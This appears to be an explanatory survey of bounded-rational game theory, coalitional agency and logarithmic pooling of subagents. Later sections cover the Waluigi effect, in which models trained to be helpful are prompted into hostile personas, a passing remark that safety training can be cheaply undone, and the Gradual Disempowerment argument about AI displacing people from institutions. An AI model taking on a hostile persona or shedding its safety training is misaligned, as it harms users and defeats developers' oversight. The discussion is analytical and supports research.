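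Interpreting β as intelligence is also a problem, because only the product of β and the payoffs affects behaviour. A hunter with a β of 5 acts exactly like one with a β of 1 who faces payoffs five times as large, so nobody could tell from choices alone whether a hunter is more intelligent or has more to gain. Similarly, in a divided mind, a subagent that gains computing power could look the same as one that wants something more strongly. The Stag Hunt is also a coordination game, without the offers and threats expected in bargaining.

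### Habits, mistakes and temporary taxes

Habits can matter more than rationality. If habit alone would make both hunters hunt stag 90 percent of the time, then even with β at 1 they have a single equilibrium, in which they hunt stag 95 percent of the time. The habit makes each reliable enough for the other. With β at 5, the hare equilibrium exists again alongside the cooperative one. Greater rationality has therefore made a bad outcome possible, although hunters whose rationality increased gradually would keep hunting stag.

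A mistaken world model can destroy cooperation too. Suppose two hunters with a β of 5 and no habits are in the cooperative equilibrium, and one comes to believe wrongly that a joint hunt fails one time in four. To her, stag is now worth 3 at best, the same as a hare, so she would hunt stag only half the time even with a perfectly reliable partner. Her partner, who understands the game and knows how she behaves, switches to hares, and then so does she. Each loses almost a point per hunt.

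Hyland hopes to use the theory to design incentives. He suggests that a designer could change what agents believe, what they want, or the environment they act in, and asks what goes wrong if the designer assumes they are perfectly rational. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a tax of 2.3 points on every hare eliminates the hare equilibrium, and hunters at either level of rationality start hunting stag. When the tax ends, hunters with a β of 5 continue to cooperate because each now trusts the other, but those with a β of 1 go back to hunting hares. A designer who expected perfectly rational hunters would therefore remove the tax too early.

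### Individual and collective free energy

Hyland and colleagues proposed to study cooperation by comparing free-energy equilibria with joint free-energy minimisation, in which the players choose their policies together to minimise their total free energy. The results can differ greatly. If the hunters with a β of 1 and no habits minimised the sum of their free energies, they would hunt stag 99 percent of the time, and each would have a free energy about 0.9 lower than in their equilibrium. But each hunter could then lower her own free energy slightly by hunting stag less often. Part of the harm would fall on her partner, who would more often come home with nothing. If both hunters did this, cooperation would break down as described above.

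*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2025) reports a similar gap in simulations of more standard active inference agents. The agents played repeated two- and three-player games, and each kept separate beliefs about every other player's internal states. The paper uses the group's expected free energy to map basins of attraction, the sets of starting conditions that lead to each equilibrium, in games such as the Stag Hunt. The group's expected free energy is "not necessarily minimised at the aggregate level", and the agreement between agent and group in the Ising model is therefore a special case.

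An equilibrium can also be bad for some players and good for others. Albarracin, de Jager and Hyland (2025), in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, warn that a group may settle in a free-energy equilibrium where a few agents control the rest in ways that harm them. They want researchers to work out what makes some equilibria better for society, and then how to steer groups towards them. The definition of the equilibrium does not help with the first task, because it only requires that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, which may be as true in a cult as in a happy family.

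### Free energy over coalitions

The Game-Theoretic Free Energy Principle, a more ambitious proposal from 2026, claims a general link between individual and collective free energy. It considers agents that each minimise their own variational free energy in a shared environment. If an agent's payoff is its negative free energy, the agents are in effect playing a game. According to the main theorem, when the agents have limited rationality and only local information, stationary points of the collective free energy correspond to approximate Nash equilibria of this game. At a stationary point, small changes make no difference to the collective free energy.

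The theorem depends on how one defines the collective free energy, which cannot be the simple sum of the players' free energies. In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, two highly rational players who minimised that sum would both cooperate, though each could gain two points by defecting alone.

*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) defines it over coalitions, meaning subsets of the agents. If P(C) is the probability of coalition C, E(C) is the coalition's energy and H(P) is the entropy of the distribution, the collective free energy is

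F(P) = Σ P(C) E(C) − H(P)/β

The distribution that minimises the free energy gives each coalition C a probability proportional to exp(βv(C)), where the coalition's value v(C) is the negative of its energy. Higher-value coalitions are therefore more likely than lower-value ones, and the ratio between their probabilities grows as β increases.

The energy comes from the agents' free energies, but the hunters' catch can serve as a simple stand-in for a coalition's value. Each hunter alone is worth 3, and the pair is worth 8 if it hunts a stag, which is 2 more than its members are worth separately. The theory uses the Harsanyi decomposition to isolate such surpluses. In larger groups, this separates what three agents achieve together from what any two of them already could. With β at 1, the pair has a probability of about 99 percent.

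In the free-energy equilibrium at the same β, however, both hunters go after the stag less than 1 percent of the time. The results differ because the distribution over coalitions favours the one that produces the most value, as if its members could make a binding agreement, whereas the equilibrium accounts for the fact that neither hunter can rely on the other. If the parts of a mind or the departments of a company cannot make binding agreements, the coalition formula will overestimate how much they cooperate.

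Unlike free-energy equilibrium, the coalition theory gives groups their own mathematical role by assigning each coalition an energy. To be an agent, a coalition would also need beliefs and a way to act on them.

### The players and the whole they form

An older line of work started from the whole. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) asked why efficient organisations tend to have specialists and a hierarchy. Each agent in the model has a limited capacity to process information, and the system as a whole maximises

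E[U] − Σᵢ Dᵢ/βᵢ

where Dᵢ measures how much information processing agent i does and βᵢ sets how cheaply it can do it. Under these limits, it pays to divide the work among experts who each handle a few tasks, but somebody then has to decide which expert gets which task. In a hospital, for example, a heart specialist can be very good at a small range of problems because a triage nurse sends the other patients elsewhere. The best arrangement is a hierarchy of experts and coordinators.

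The formula closely resembles the one for a single agent that minimises G, but has one cost for each member instead of one for the whole agent. All the members serve a single utility function, so the 2018 model describes a whole whose parts do not conflict. In a free-energy equilibrium, the players are agents that do conflict, but they do not form a larger agent. The equilibrium is just a list of their policies and cannot itself be a player in a larger game, which the Prague group's first condition for a theory would require.

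A modeller could add a company to the game as another player alongside its employees. The company's biased model can cover what other players do and observe, so it could favour histories in which employees work late. Hyland calls such preferences "social preferences". They come close to Kulveit's example of a corporation that wants loyal workers. But a history records only states, observations and actions, so the company can want its employees to behave loyally and cannot directly want them to be loyal. The company would also be a separate player with influence over its employees, rather than an agent made up of them.

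Hyland acknowledges this gap, saying that how a group of agents can become a collective with coherent beliefs and desires is "a largely unsolved problem". He suggests looking for conditions under which the group acquires its own prediction and preference models. If the group also minimised the divergence between the two, it would be a superagent of the same kind as its members.

In some games, one can already construct preferences for the group. In the Stag Hunt, one can give the pair a score of 3 if both hunt hare, 1 if both hunt stag and 0 if they choose differently. When only one hunter changes her choice, this score changes by exactly as much as her own payoff. Game theorists call such a score a potential, and many games, including matching pennies, do not have one.

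Suppose the hunters take turns choosing, have no habits, and can see each other's latest choice. Each outcome's probability is then proportional to exp(β × score), just as the probability of a pattern in the Ising model follows from its energy. A single agent's biased model has the same formula, with utility in place of the score. If β is 1, both hunt hare 81 percent of the time and both hunt stag 11 percent of the time. If β is 5, joint hare hunts are about 22,000 times as common as joint stag hunts. An observer who treated the pair as one agent would conclude that it strongly prefers hares, although each hunter would rather share a stag.

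## Coalitional agency and the pooling of subagents' beliefs

An observer can ascribe preferences to the Stag Hunt pair, but the hunters never agreed to act as one agent. Richard Ngo has asked what such an agreement would look like. In March 2025, shortly after leaving OpenAI to work independently, he sketched a theory he calls coalitional agency, in which an agent is a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, and each subagent is a coalition of smaller ones. He avoids the word "hierarchical" because he wants the same rules to hold at every level.

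### Conflict inside an active inference agent

Expected utility theory is one of two serious candidates Ngo sees for a theory of how agents understand and influence the world. It works well for games and bargaining, but it treats goals and beliefs as separate. In practice, he argues, an agent builds both from the same concepts, so they change together. For example, a child who wants to be a vet often changes ambition after learning what vets do all day. Agents also rely on habits they learned by trial and error, long before they understood why those habits work.

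Active inference does better here because it represents goals and beliefs in the same way. Ngo objects that it treats an agent's parts as cooperative. The layers of the generative model exchange predictions and errors until they are consistent, and only interactions between agents are strategic. This makes the individual agent a special level, which is incompatible with a scale-free theory.

He also finds it unrealistic, because an agent's goals often conflict, and any goal that can learn from experience should learn to avoid or win those conflicts. For example, someone who wants to exercise may put her running clothes by the bed at night so that her wish to stay in bed is less likely to win in the morning.

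### Alice, Bob and the cakes

Ngo approaches coalitional agency from two directions. He first asks what several expected utility maximisers would become if they merged. The standard answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that, under assumptions that seem reasonable, if the merged agent also maximises expected utility, its utility function must be a weighted average of its members' functions.

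In Ngo's example, Alice and Bob each want as many cakes as possible and value every cake equally. If there are ten cakes, and Alice's weight is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, the merged agent gives all ten to Alice. If the weights are swapped, Bob gets them all. With equal weights, the merged agent is indifferent between all divisions, so anyone could sway it with a tiny bribe.

Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cakes. But the merged agent, as an expected utility maximiser, would have no reason to insist on the toss, and the loser would have a strong reason to back out. Ngo thinks the underlying problem is that nothing in a weighted average protects Alice's and Bob's separate interests after the merger. They may want their joint agent to value fairness between them, but it can't do so. Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom on similar grounds, arguing that rational agents should be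 able to commit to fairness. The axiom is the assumption in expected utility theory that rules out a strict preference for such a coin toss.

Alice and Bob can also lie about what they want. Ngo therefore expects them to agree on an incentive-compatible procedure, one in which each of them does best by being honest. The best-known example is "I cut, you choose". If Alice cuts a cake and Bob picks a piece, her safest cut makes two pieces that she values equally, and he takes the one he likes better. Subagents could also vote, each take charge of one type of decision, or let one of them decide whom to delegate to. A procedure also covers decisions that nobody foresaw. For example, the founders of a company can agree on the board's voting rules without having to settle every future vote in advance, which would be impossible.

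One commenter objected that the example underestimates agents who value every cake equally, because such agents don't mind risk. Suppose each agent could make five cakes alone, and together they could make eleven for whichever of them is easier to supply that day. If each is equally likely to be the easier one to supply, a merged agent with equal weights gives each an average of 5.5 cakes, so both should accept the merger. If each extra cake matters less than the last, maximizing a weighted average of their utilities still divides the cakes sensibly. With square-root utilities and equal weights, each agent gets five out of ten cakes.

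Ngo accepted all of this but replied that the deal fails whenever the bargaining is less than ideal. Alice and Bob both have reasons to misreport how hard they are to supply, and whoever realises that no more cakes are coming has a reason to defect. An ally of Alice's could also divert Bob's resources to her by offering the pair cheap pies on the condition that Alice eats them.

Another commenter made a more general case for expected utility. Two AI systems that merge would not settle for a deal if another was better for both, so they should pick a Pareto-optimal one. Every such deal maximises some weighted average of their utilities, though the systems may have to toss a coin between several deals that score equally well. The argument is correct if the systems can verify each other's utilities and enforce the result. Ngo's examples concern agents that can do neither, and these agents may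 be unable to reach a Pareto-optimal deal.

A third commenter thought that the demand for incentive compatibility was empty, because a standard result called the revelation principle lets one turn any procedure into an honest one by building the participants' lies into it. This shows that the term "incentive compatible" doesn't identify a particular kind of organisation. The principle doesn't help Alice and Bob achieve a weighted average of their true utilities, because the honest version of a manipulated procedure only reproduces the manipulated result.

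### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo's second route starts with an active inference agent and tries to make it robust to internal conflict. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. Subagents are small if the standard of consistency is strict, such as a person's beliefs and desires about a single object, but a whole ideology can be one subagent if the standard is looser.

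When parts of an active inference agent disagree about what will happen, the usual method averages their predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones. A part can then gain influence by exaggerating its confidence. Ngo would instead use a prediction market, with the prices serving as the whole agent's beliefs. If the market price of rain is 0.30 and a subagent thinks the true probability is 0.60, it can pay 0.30 for a share that is worth 1 if it rains, and expect to double its money. Subagents can specialise in what they know best, and they profit by correcting prices that contradict each other.

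A market works less well for actions than for beliefs. A subagent that expects a dinner party can profit by betting on any part of it, such as the purchase of wine, but one that wants to hold the party has to control the invitations, the shopping and the cooking. Ngo therefore suggests auctioning the right to carry out a whole plan, as in Caspar Oesterheld's scheme. A subagent that expects a reward of 5 from its plan should not bid 6, although one commenter noted that it might do so to mislead its rivals and profit later. Ngo admits to being confused about how planning by expected free energy works, but suspects that it encourages subagents to oversell their plans.

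Markets can't settle disagreements about values, because no later event can show whether a bet on what is valuable was right. For these disagreements, Ngo proposes voting by random ballot, where the agent draws one vote at random and adopts it. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to this rule because it involves chance, and the rule also encourages compromise. Suppose one part of a person wants a holiday in the mountains and another wants the beach, and each values its favourite at 10, a lake at 7 and the other's favourite at 0. If they vote for their favourites, each can expect 5 on average, so both do better by agreeing to vote for the lake. Repeated deals of this kind would produce coalitions of coalitions. One drawback Ngo sees is that a subagent may start from an extreme position to win bigger concessions.

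The vote produces a probability distribution over outcomes, and Ngo would judge a plan by how far its results diverge from that distribution. The distribution in his repair is thus very like a preference prior, except that the subagents have negotiated it.

Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is that expected utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often choose something like these markets, auctions and votes. He finds some support in Critch's theorem, in which the players who predict best gain influence. That shift in influence worried Kulveit and Hadshar, but Ngo reads it as a sign that bargainers would adopt a kind of prediction market.

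The hypothesis matters because a bare decision procedure has no beliefs or goals. Like the contract in Jan Kulveit's voting example, it would not count as an agent. If Ngo is right, the procedure's prices and votes can stand in for beliefs and goals. They are still different kinds of object from the subagents' beliefs and goals, and Ngo has not shown that such a coalition could trade in another market one level up.

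One commenter suggested a more uniform design with two markets of the same type. In the Jeffrey–Bolker version of decision theory, one can write an agent's preferences as two probability distributions over the same events, one for how likely they are and one for how much they should happen. Each market could then handle one distribution. The commenter conceded that it is hard to say how bets on what should happen would pay out.

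### Doubts about coalitions

Several critics questioned whether agents need subagents. One pointed out that an individual can choose to listen to other agents and do what a coalition of them would endorse, without being made of them. Ngo compared this to doing economics without companies because people could make all the same contracts individually. Treating a company as a unit makes it possible to discuss its HR policy and the political battles over it, which are hard to see in a list of contracts. The critic replied that individuals should still count as agents in their own right.

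Another critic, who had heard Ngo speak at a conference, understood him to define all agents as coalitions. Taken literally, that definition means agents divide into smaller agents forever. It also doesn't seem to fit a simple chess program, which searches for good moves with a fixed scoring rule and contains no subagents. Ngo replied that the division stops at agents with very narrow tasks, where there is little difference between a planner and a reflex. For instance, a subagent for picking up a cup might assign 1 to success within the next second, 0 to failure and −10 to knocking the cup over.

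He also granted that a perfect planner would not need a coalition. The chess program Stockfish can ignore conventional wisdom because it calculates so far ahead. Nobody can plan that well in the real world, so it helps to have another subagent that doesn't understand a clever plan but can warn that such plans tend to fail.

The critic expected successful coalitions to turn into ordinary agents over time, and gave the Portuguese man o' war as an example. This colony of specialised organisms cooperates so closely that it looks and acts like one jellyfish. Subagents might also pick a leader at random. Ngo replied that this is far from Pareto optimal. He is right if each extra cake is worth less than the one before. With square-root utilities, an even split of ten cakes is worth 2.24 to each side, while a coin toss for all of them is worth 1.58. But in his original cake example, the coin toss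 loses nothing.

He admitted that coalitions can be unstable, as when a democracy falls to a dictator, but argued that dictatorships tend to lose out to other countries. Another commenter doubted that this disadvantage will last once AI can do most jobs, because a dictator will no longer depend on the population.

A commenter who judges theories of agency by whether they help to build safe AI raised a related objection. The commenter argued that a powerful system should keep its goals even when it discovers facts and concepts that its designers did not know about, and that this would be hard to prove for a coalition because conflicts between subagents with limited intelligence are messy. The commenter conceded that no rival theory of bounded agents offers such a proof either. Another participant asked why the goals should stay fixed if people endorse the process that changes them. That is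 close to Kulveit's view, but it requires proving that the process is stable, which Ngo has not done for his markets and votes.

One commenter also criticized the demand for the same rules at every level. An animal's organs live or die together, so they have strong evolutionary reasons to cooperate, while separate animals have partly separate fates and more reason to compete. The commenter therefore expected the individual to be a special level for any evolved agent, and perhaps for a language model too, since developers train each model as a unit. This also weakens the man o' war example, because the man o' war's parts can't survive alone, whereas an employee can resign. Companies may therefore stay coalitions even if colonies of organisms don't.

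Ngo himself told the second critic that the idea needs much more mathematics before it becomes a meaningful theory.

### Agents as probability distributions

Ngo supplied some of this mathematics in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper with Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor of the University of Chicago that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. The paper defines an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, each with a probability above zero, and no longer uses markets, auctions or votes.

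Lee, Kondor and Ngo credit this idea to active inference. An agent that likes cats, for example, assigns a high probability to seeing itself pet one. The agent acts by drawing an outcome at random from its probability distribution. Unlike a full active inference agent, it has no hidden states to infer, no observations to learn from and no plans to compare. The same distribution serves as its beliefs, its preferences and a description of its behaviour.

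A group of agents P₁, …, Pₙ then needs a rule for forming a joint distribution P. The paper uses logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = (1/Z) Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

Here o is an outcome, the weights βᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The obvious alternative is linear pooling, which averages the probabilities themselves:

P(o) = Σᵢ βᵢ Pᵢ(o)

Linear pooling amounts to picking a member at random and letting it decide. Random ballots work the same way if nobody bargains, so the paper's argument against linear pooling also counts against the simplest form of Ngo's earlier voting proposal. In a logarithmic pool, each member almost has a veto, because the pool assigns a very low probability to any outcome that one member considers nearly impossible.

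The paper gives several reasons for logarithmic pooling. If an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its probability, averaging the members' utilities and converting the average back into probabilities produces the logarithmic pool. The pool is also the distribution with the smallest weighted average KL divergence from the members' distributions. This divergence is measured in the same direction as in the free-energy games, from what an agent expects to what it wants. A group that could bring about any distribution, and minimised its members' average divergence, would therefore choose the logarithmic pool.

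A further reason comes from neural networks. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging the scores of several models is equivalent to pooling their probabilities logarithmically. The paper suggests that a single trained network may likewise be a pool of its components, and cites methods that write a network's parameters as a sum of simpler parts. This step is doubtful because most networks have nonlinear layers, so summing the parts' parameters does not generally sum their final scores.

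The logarithmic pool averages utilities, which Ngo criticised in the cake example, and his criticism still partly applies. Suppose Alice's probability for a division rises by a factor of e with each cake she receives, and Bob's does the same for his cakes. If Alice's weight is 0.51, the merged agent gives her about 5.2 of the ten cakes on average, rather than all of them, because it draws outcomes at random instead of choosing the best one. But with equal weights, it is just as likely to give all the cakes to Alice as to split them evenly, so it still has no preference for fairness.

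The pool has the same form at every level. If a company pools its employees' beliefs within each department and then pools the departments' beliefs, it gets the same distribution as pooling all the employees' beliefs at once, provided that the weights add up correctly. The pool therefore meets Kulveit's first condition better than markets and votes do. It also gives a coalition its own distribution, whereas the coalition free energy in the previous section gave it only a value and a probability.

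The same mathematics makes subagents very hard to identify. The paper proves that any agent is a logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents. An agent that chooses between two options with equal probability could consist of two moderate subagents, which choose the first option with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, or two extreme ones, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The agent would behave the same way in both cases, so nobody could tell from its behaviour which pair it contained. The theorem also applies to each subagent in turn, so it offers no stopping point to the critic who worried about endless division.

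### When every member gains

To decide whether an agent benefits from joining a group, the paper compares two averages of the agent's utility, log Pᵢ. One is over the outcomes the group would produce, and the other is over the outcomes the agent would produce alone. The difference is the welfare gap:

Δᵢ = Σₒ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σₒ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the gap is positive for all the members, the group is strictly unanimous.

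With only two outcomes, pooling can't benefit every agent. Suppose two equally weighted agents have probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). Their pool is about (0.71, 0.29). The group chooses the first outcome, which both prefer, more often than the second agent would alone but less often than the first agent would, so the second agent gains 0.045 nats and the first loses 0.125. In general, the pool lies between the two agents' probabilities. If they prefer the same outcome, the one with the stronger preference loses. If they prefer different outcomes, both lose.

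With three outcomes, everyone can gain. Imagine two friends who often eat out. When eating alone, both choose Italian food 60 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the first nearly always chooses Thai and the second nearly always chooses Mexican, and each strongly dislikes the other's second choice.

| | Thai | Mexican | Italian | Each friend's gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First friend alone | 0.3999 | 0.0001 | 0.6 | |
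| Second friend alone | 0.0001 | 0.3999 | 0.6 | |
| Linear pool | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.66 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.979 | +0.07 |

In the logarithmic pool, the friends veto each other's alternatives and almost always eat Italian, whereas in the linear pool each has to eat a meal she hates one time in five. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that a linear pool can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Their general construction for logarithmic pools, like the restaurant example, has one outcome that everybody likes and a private alternative for each member.

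Such agreement isn't always possible. Suppose three agents each choose a different outcome 98 percent of the time and divide the remaining 2 percent evenly. Each gains only if the group chooses its favourite more than 98 percent of the time, which can't happen for all three, whatever the weights. The paper describes agents like these as fundamentally incompatible. It also shows that nearly identical agents can't generally all gain from pooling. A strictly unanimous group needs members who differ substantially but have something in common.

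### Log-probability as a measure of welfare

These theorems depend heavily on the definition of welfare. In the two-outcome example, both agents prefer the first outcome. If the group always chose it, the first agent would gain 0.28 nats and the second 0.16. The impossibility therefore arises because a logarithmic pool can't assign either of two outcomes a higher probability than the highest any member assigns it, not because the agents' interests conflict.

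The friends don't need each other either. If the first friend simply ate Italian every time, she would gain 0.16 nats on her own, more than twice as much as she gains from the pool. The paper's formula for the gap explains why:

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H is entropy, and in the restaurant example the three terms are about 0.67, 0.11 and 0.49, which leaves 0.07. The last term can never help the agent, so the agent can gain only if the group's choices are less spread out than its own. A linear pool is always more spread out than its members are on average, unless they are all the same, so the members cannot all gain.

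An agent whose utility is log Pᵢ should always choose its most probable outcome, yet the paper assumes that it draws from Pᵢ at random when alone. Part of what the paper counts as a benefit of cooperation therefore comes from reducing this randomness. By the paper's measure, any agent that has a preference would gain from this reduction without joining a group. For example, a developer can make a language model less random by lowering its temperature, which makes likely words even likelier.

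One could instead suppose that the agent wants outcomes in exactly the proportions its distribution gives, as a person might like some variety in her meals. Active inference often scores plans by how far their expected outcomes diverge from the preference prior, which fits this reading. An agent that acts alone already has a divergence of zero, so it can never gain by joining a group. By that standard, each friend is 0.49 nats worse off in the pool. The paper's measure falls between the two readings, since the agent behaves as though it wanted a mixture but benefits as though it wanted its favourite outcome.

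Another, older problem is separating predictions from wishes. A forecaster who gives rain a 90 percent probability is not better off when it rains, and a language model can correctly predict the next murder in a crime novel without wanting it to happen. The paper initially gives each agent a separate welfare function, so all the agents can sometimes gain even when there are only two outcomes. For example, if two agents prefer different outcomes and each usually brings about the one it likes less, a compromise helps both. But agents that work against their own wishes are odd examples of agents, which is presumably why the paper goes on to derive welfare from behaviour.

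Logarithmic pooling isn't incentive-compatible either. If the first agent in the two-outcome example reports (0.99, 0.01) instead of its true (0.8, 0.2), the pool moves to about (0.92, 0.08), and the agent's loss of 0.125 nats becomes a gain of 0.17. Ngo found the same fault in averaging predictions. The paper takes the members' distributions and weights as given, so it doesn't model the strategic behaviour that Ngo complained was missing from active inference.

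The measure also doesn't capture the harm in Kulveit's cult example. If a group changes its members until their distributions match its own, every welfare gap is zero, so no member counts as worse off.

### Gains that do not reach the parts

The paper's most useful theorem about parts and wholes is that an agent can gain from joining a group even when one of its subagents loses. The example given is a person who fits well into a productive group even though her desire to sleep does not.

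Suppose a woman works on 60 percent of her evenings. She is an equally weighted pool of an ambitious part that would work on 95 percent of evenings and a tired part that would work on 10 percent. She then joins a colleague who works on 77 percent of evenings, and with equal weights the pair works on 69 percent. The paper compares each agent with what it would do alone, as in the third column of the table. The last column instead uses the woman's evenings before she joined her colleague as the baseline.

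| | Evenings of work if it decided alone | Gain compared with deciding alone | Gain compared with her earlier life |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 60% | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Ambitious part | 95% | −0.78 | +0.28 |
| Tired part | 10% | −1.30 | −0.20 |

By the paper's measure, the woman benefits and both of her parts lose. This comparison is strange because neither part had sole control of her before. The last column gives a more natural comparison, in which the ambitious part gains and the tired part loses. Measured this way, the woman's gain is exactly the weighted average of her parts' gains, so she can benefit slightly even when one of them loses a lot.

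The paper also shows that a strictly unanimous group can lose its unanimity when a member is split into subagents, even though the group's behaviour stays the same. Ngo's theory was supposed to be scale-free. The pooling rule is scale-free, but whether everyone benefits depends on who counts as a member. If an AI serves a divided person, a deal she accepts as a whole may still be bad for part of her, and her acceptance won't reveal it.

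Splitting an agent into subagents is harmless if the subagents are identical copies of it or differ from it only slightly, because they gain when it gains. The parts of a mind that people find interesting usually differ from the whole more than that.

### Luigi and Waluigi

The paper's last results concern the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in the Mario games. Users of language models have reported that after developers train a model to have a good trait, such as helpfulness, it can become easier to prompt the model into showing the opposite trait. The paper treats the model as a logarithmic pool of personas, in which Luigi is a benevolent persona and Waluigi is one with opposite preferences.

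Suppose a model can be helpful or hostile and has three personas. Luigi is helpful 90 percent of the time, Waluigi 10 percent and a neutral persona 50 percent. If their weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the model is helpful about 61 percent of the time. Now suppose training raises Luigi's weight to 0.5 but must leave the model's behaviour unchanged. To offset the increase, Waluigi's weight must rise to 0.3 and the neutral persona's must fall to 0.2.

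The theorem generalises this to any number of personas and allows the model's behaviour to change slightly. If Luigi's weight rises by more than that small change can account for, either personas opposed to Luigi must gain weight or other personas on Luigi's side must lose some. The paper's summary, that bringing out Luigi induces Waluigi, holds only if those other personas on Luigi's side cannot lose weight.

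A more serious limitation is the assumption that the model barely changes. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, and the paper shows that such a penalty amounts to the same kind of limit. But developers train a model to be helpful because they want its behaviour to change. If training is allowed to make the model helpful more often, Luigi's weight can rise without any contribution from Waluigi. The theorem also covers only shifts in weight between existing personas, so it doesn't explain where Waluigi comes from.

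The paper then proposes a remedy called Waluigi shattering, in which developers deliberately bring out the hostile persona and then suppress it. Suppose harmful outputs have a probability of 10 percent, and developers can make only small changes to the model along certain directions, each corresponding to a persona. How far they can lower the probability depends on how closely some combination of these directions matches the difference between harmful and harmless outputs. With a perfect match and a change of size 0.1 in the paper's units, they can lower it by about 3 percentage points. If the available directions capture only half of the difference, they can lower it by about 1.5 points. Bringing out Waluigi adds a direction, and if this direction captures something about harmful outputs that the others miss, developers can lower the probability further.

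This proof is correct, but little in it is specific to hostile personas, since any new direction with the same property would help, including a benevolent one. The comparison also ignores any drawbacks of bringing out Waluigi, although training a model to misbehave could use up part of the permitted change and might itself be dangerous. If ordinary training can already adjust the model in every direction, a new persona adds nothing.

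Lee, Kondor and Ngo did not test either result on a language model or run any other experiments. They call the analysis a "theoretical baseline" and say its personas need not correspond to anything researchers could find inside a network. To test it, researchers would have to identify a model's personas independently, measure their weights before and after training, and check whether the hostile personas gained weight when the theorem requires it. They could not infer these weights from the model's outputs alone, because infinitely many sets of personas fit the same behaviour.

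## The Prague group's work on language models and institutions

The Prague group has worked on language models since 2023 and has also written about what AI may do to states and economies. *Natural and artificial intelligence*, a Center for Theoretical Study web page about the group, lists active inference among the sources of the group's methods, along with machine learning, information theory, network theory and ecology.

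### Language models as unusual active inference agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares language models with the agents that active inference describes. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of texts, a stage called pre-training. Some alignment researchers had concluded that the resulting model was a pure predictor, or a simulator of the people who wrote the texts, and had begun to base safety ideas on this view. Kulveit told Filan that he wanted to show that this purely predictive state is unstable.

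In both active inference and language model training, a generative model adjusts to reduce prediction error. Pre-training corresponds to perception, with text in place of light and sound. A language model's outputs correspond to actions, because people post them online, carry out the plans in them or feed them into other software. In Markov blanket terms, the outputs are active states and the training texts are sensory states.

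The paper uses this comparison to explain why language models present false information as fact. It describes someone whose only sensory input is overheard conversation, which jumps every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. If this listener hears that heretics must die, they can't tell whether the words come from medieval history, a fantasy tale or a video game. A model trained on such input has to allow for many possible contexts, and invented worlds seem as real to it as the actual one. The paper suggests giving the training texts a more stable context and marking which words the model produced itself. Confusion about context explains some errors less well, such as when a model invents a court case for a lawyer who plainly asked for real ones, because the model has not mistaken the context there.

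Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues had argued that living things differ fundamentally from language models because they learn by acting. Kulveit and colleagues considered this a difference of degree. When a person moves her hand, what she sees changes at once. In 2023, developers trained a new generation of models about once a year, and the training data reflected little of what the previous generation had done. The feedback from a model's actions to its learning was therefore missing or very slow.

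Filan objected that the loop closes with every word, since each word a model produces becomes part of its input for the next. Kulveit agreed but compared this to short-term memory, because the model learns nothing lasting from it. He guessed that a model that only observes during pre-training will have difficulty developing a good understanding of cause and effect later.

### The prediction about closing the loop

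*Predictive Minds* describes three ways the loop could close, each tighter than the one before. A model's outputs could reach the web and become training data for its successor. Developers could train the next version on users' conversations with the current one. Or the model could learn continuously from users' responses. The paper predicted that models would become more self-aware as the loop tightened. They would also start to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody was trying to make them more like agents.

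In the argument about self-awareness, a model is like a person who sees only the feeds of dozens of security cameras. She can find herself on the screens most easily by waving. Filan suggested that she could also look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agreed that there are other ways but thought they were slower and less reliable. He saw an early sign of the slow loop in 2024, when models from companies other than OpenAI often identified themselves as ChatGPT, presumably because the web was full of conversations with it.

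Today's AI agents write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. Developers also train them on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. These systems learn from the results of their actions far more quickly than in the yearly cycle the paper described, although much of this learning happens in training environments rather than with real users. The paper correctly predicted that commercial incentives would push developers in this direction. Its more distinctive claim, that a drive to change the world would arise from prediction alone, remains unconfirmed because developers deliberately rewarded these agents for acting.

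That claim is also open to doubt, because developers collect the texts before pre-training begins. Each update moves the model towards the texts and never rewards it for having made them easier to predict. Suppose a model overuses a phrase, people copy it, and the next model finds the phrase easier to predict. The world has moved towards the first model's predictions, but neither model has learned to seek that result. The paper partly allows for this by requiring successive models to be similar enough to identify with each other.

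The comparison with active inference is weakest at the preference prior. Filan noted that a pre-trained model has nothing like a person's fixed preference for warmth. Kulveit agreed, but suggested that later training fixes some beliefs in a similar way, such as beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan pointed out that anyone can undo the safety training of a very large model for less than a hundred dollars. Kulveit explained that evolved preferences influence everything a person learns from birth, whereas developers add a model's preferences as a patch at the end.

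### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit had worried about superagents moving their thinking from people to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this worry into a detailed argument about economies, states and cultures, which the paper calls "societal systems".

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think it matters even more that the systems can't function without people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. Someone who buys coffee has the money for it mainly because somebody needs her work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how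 much it can harm them.

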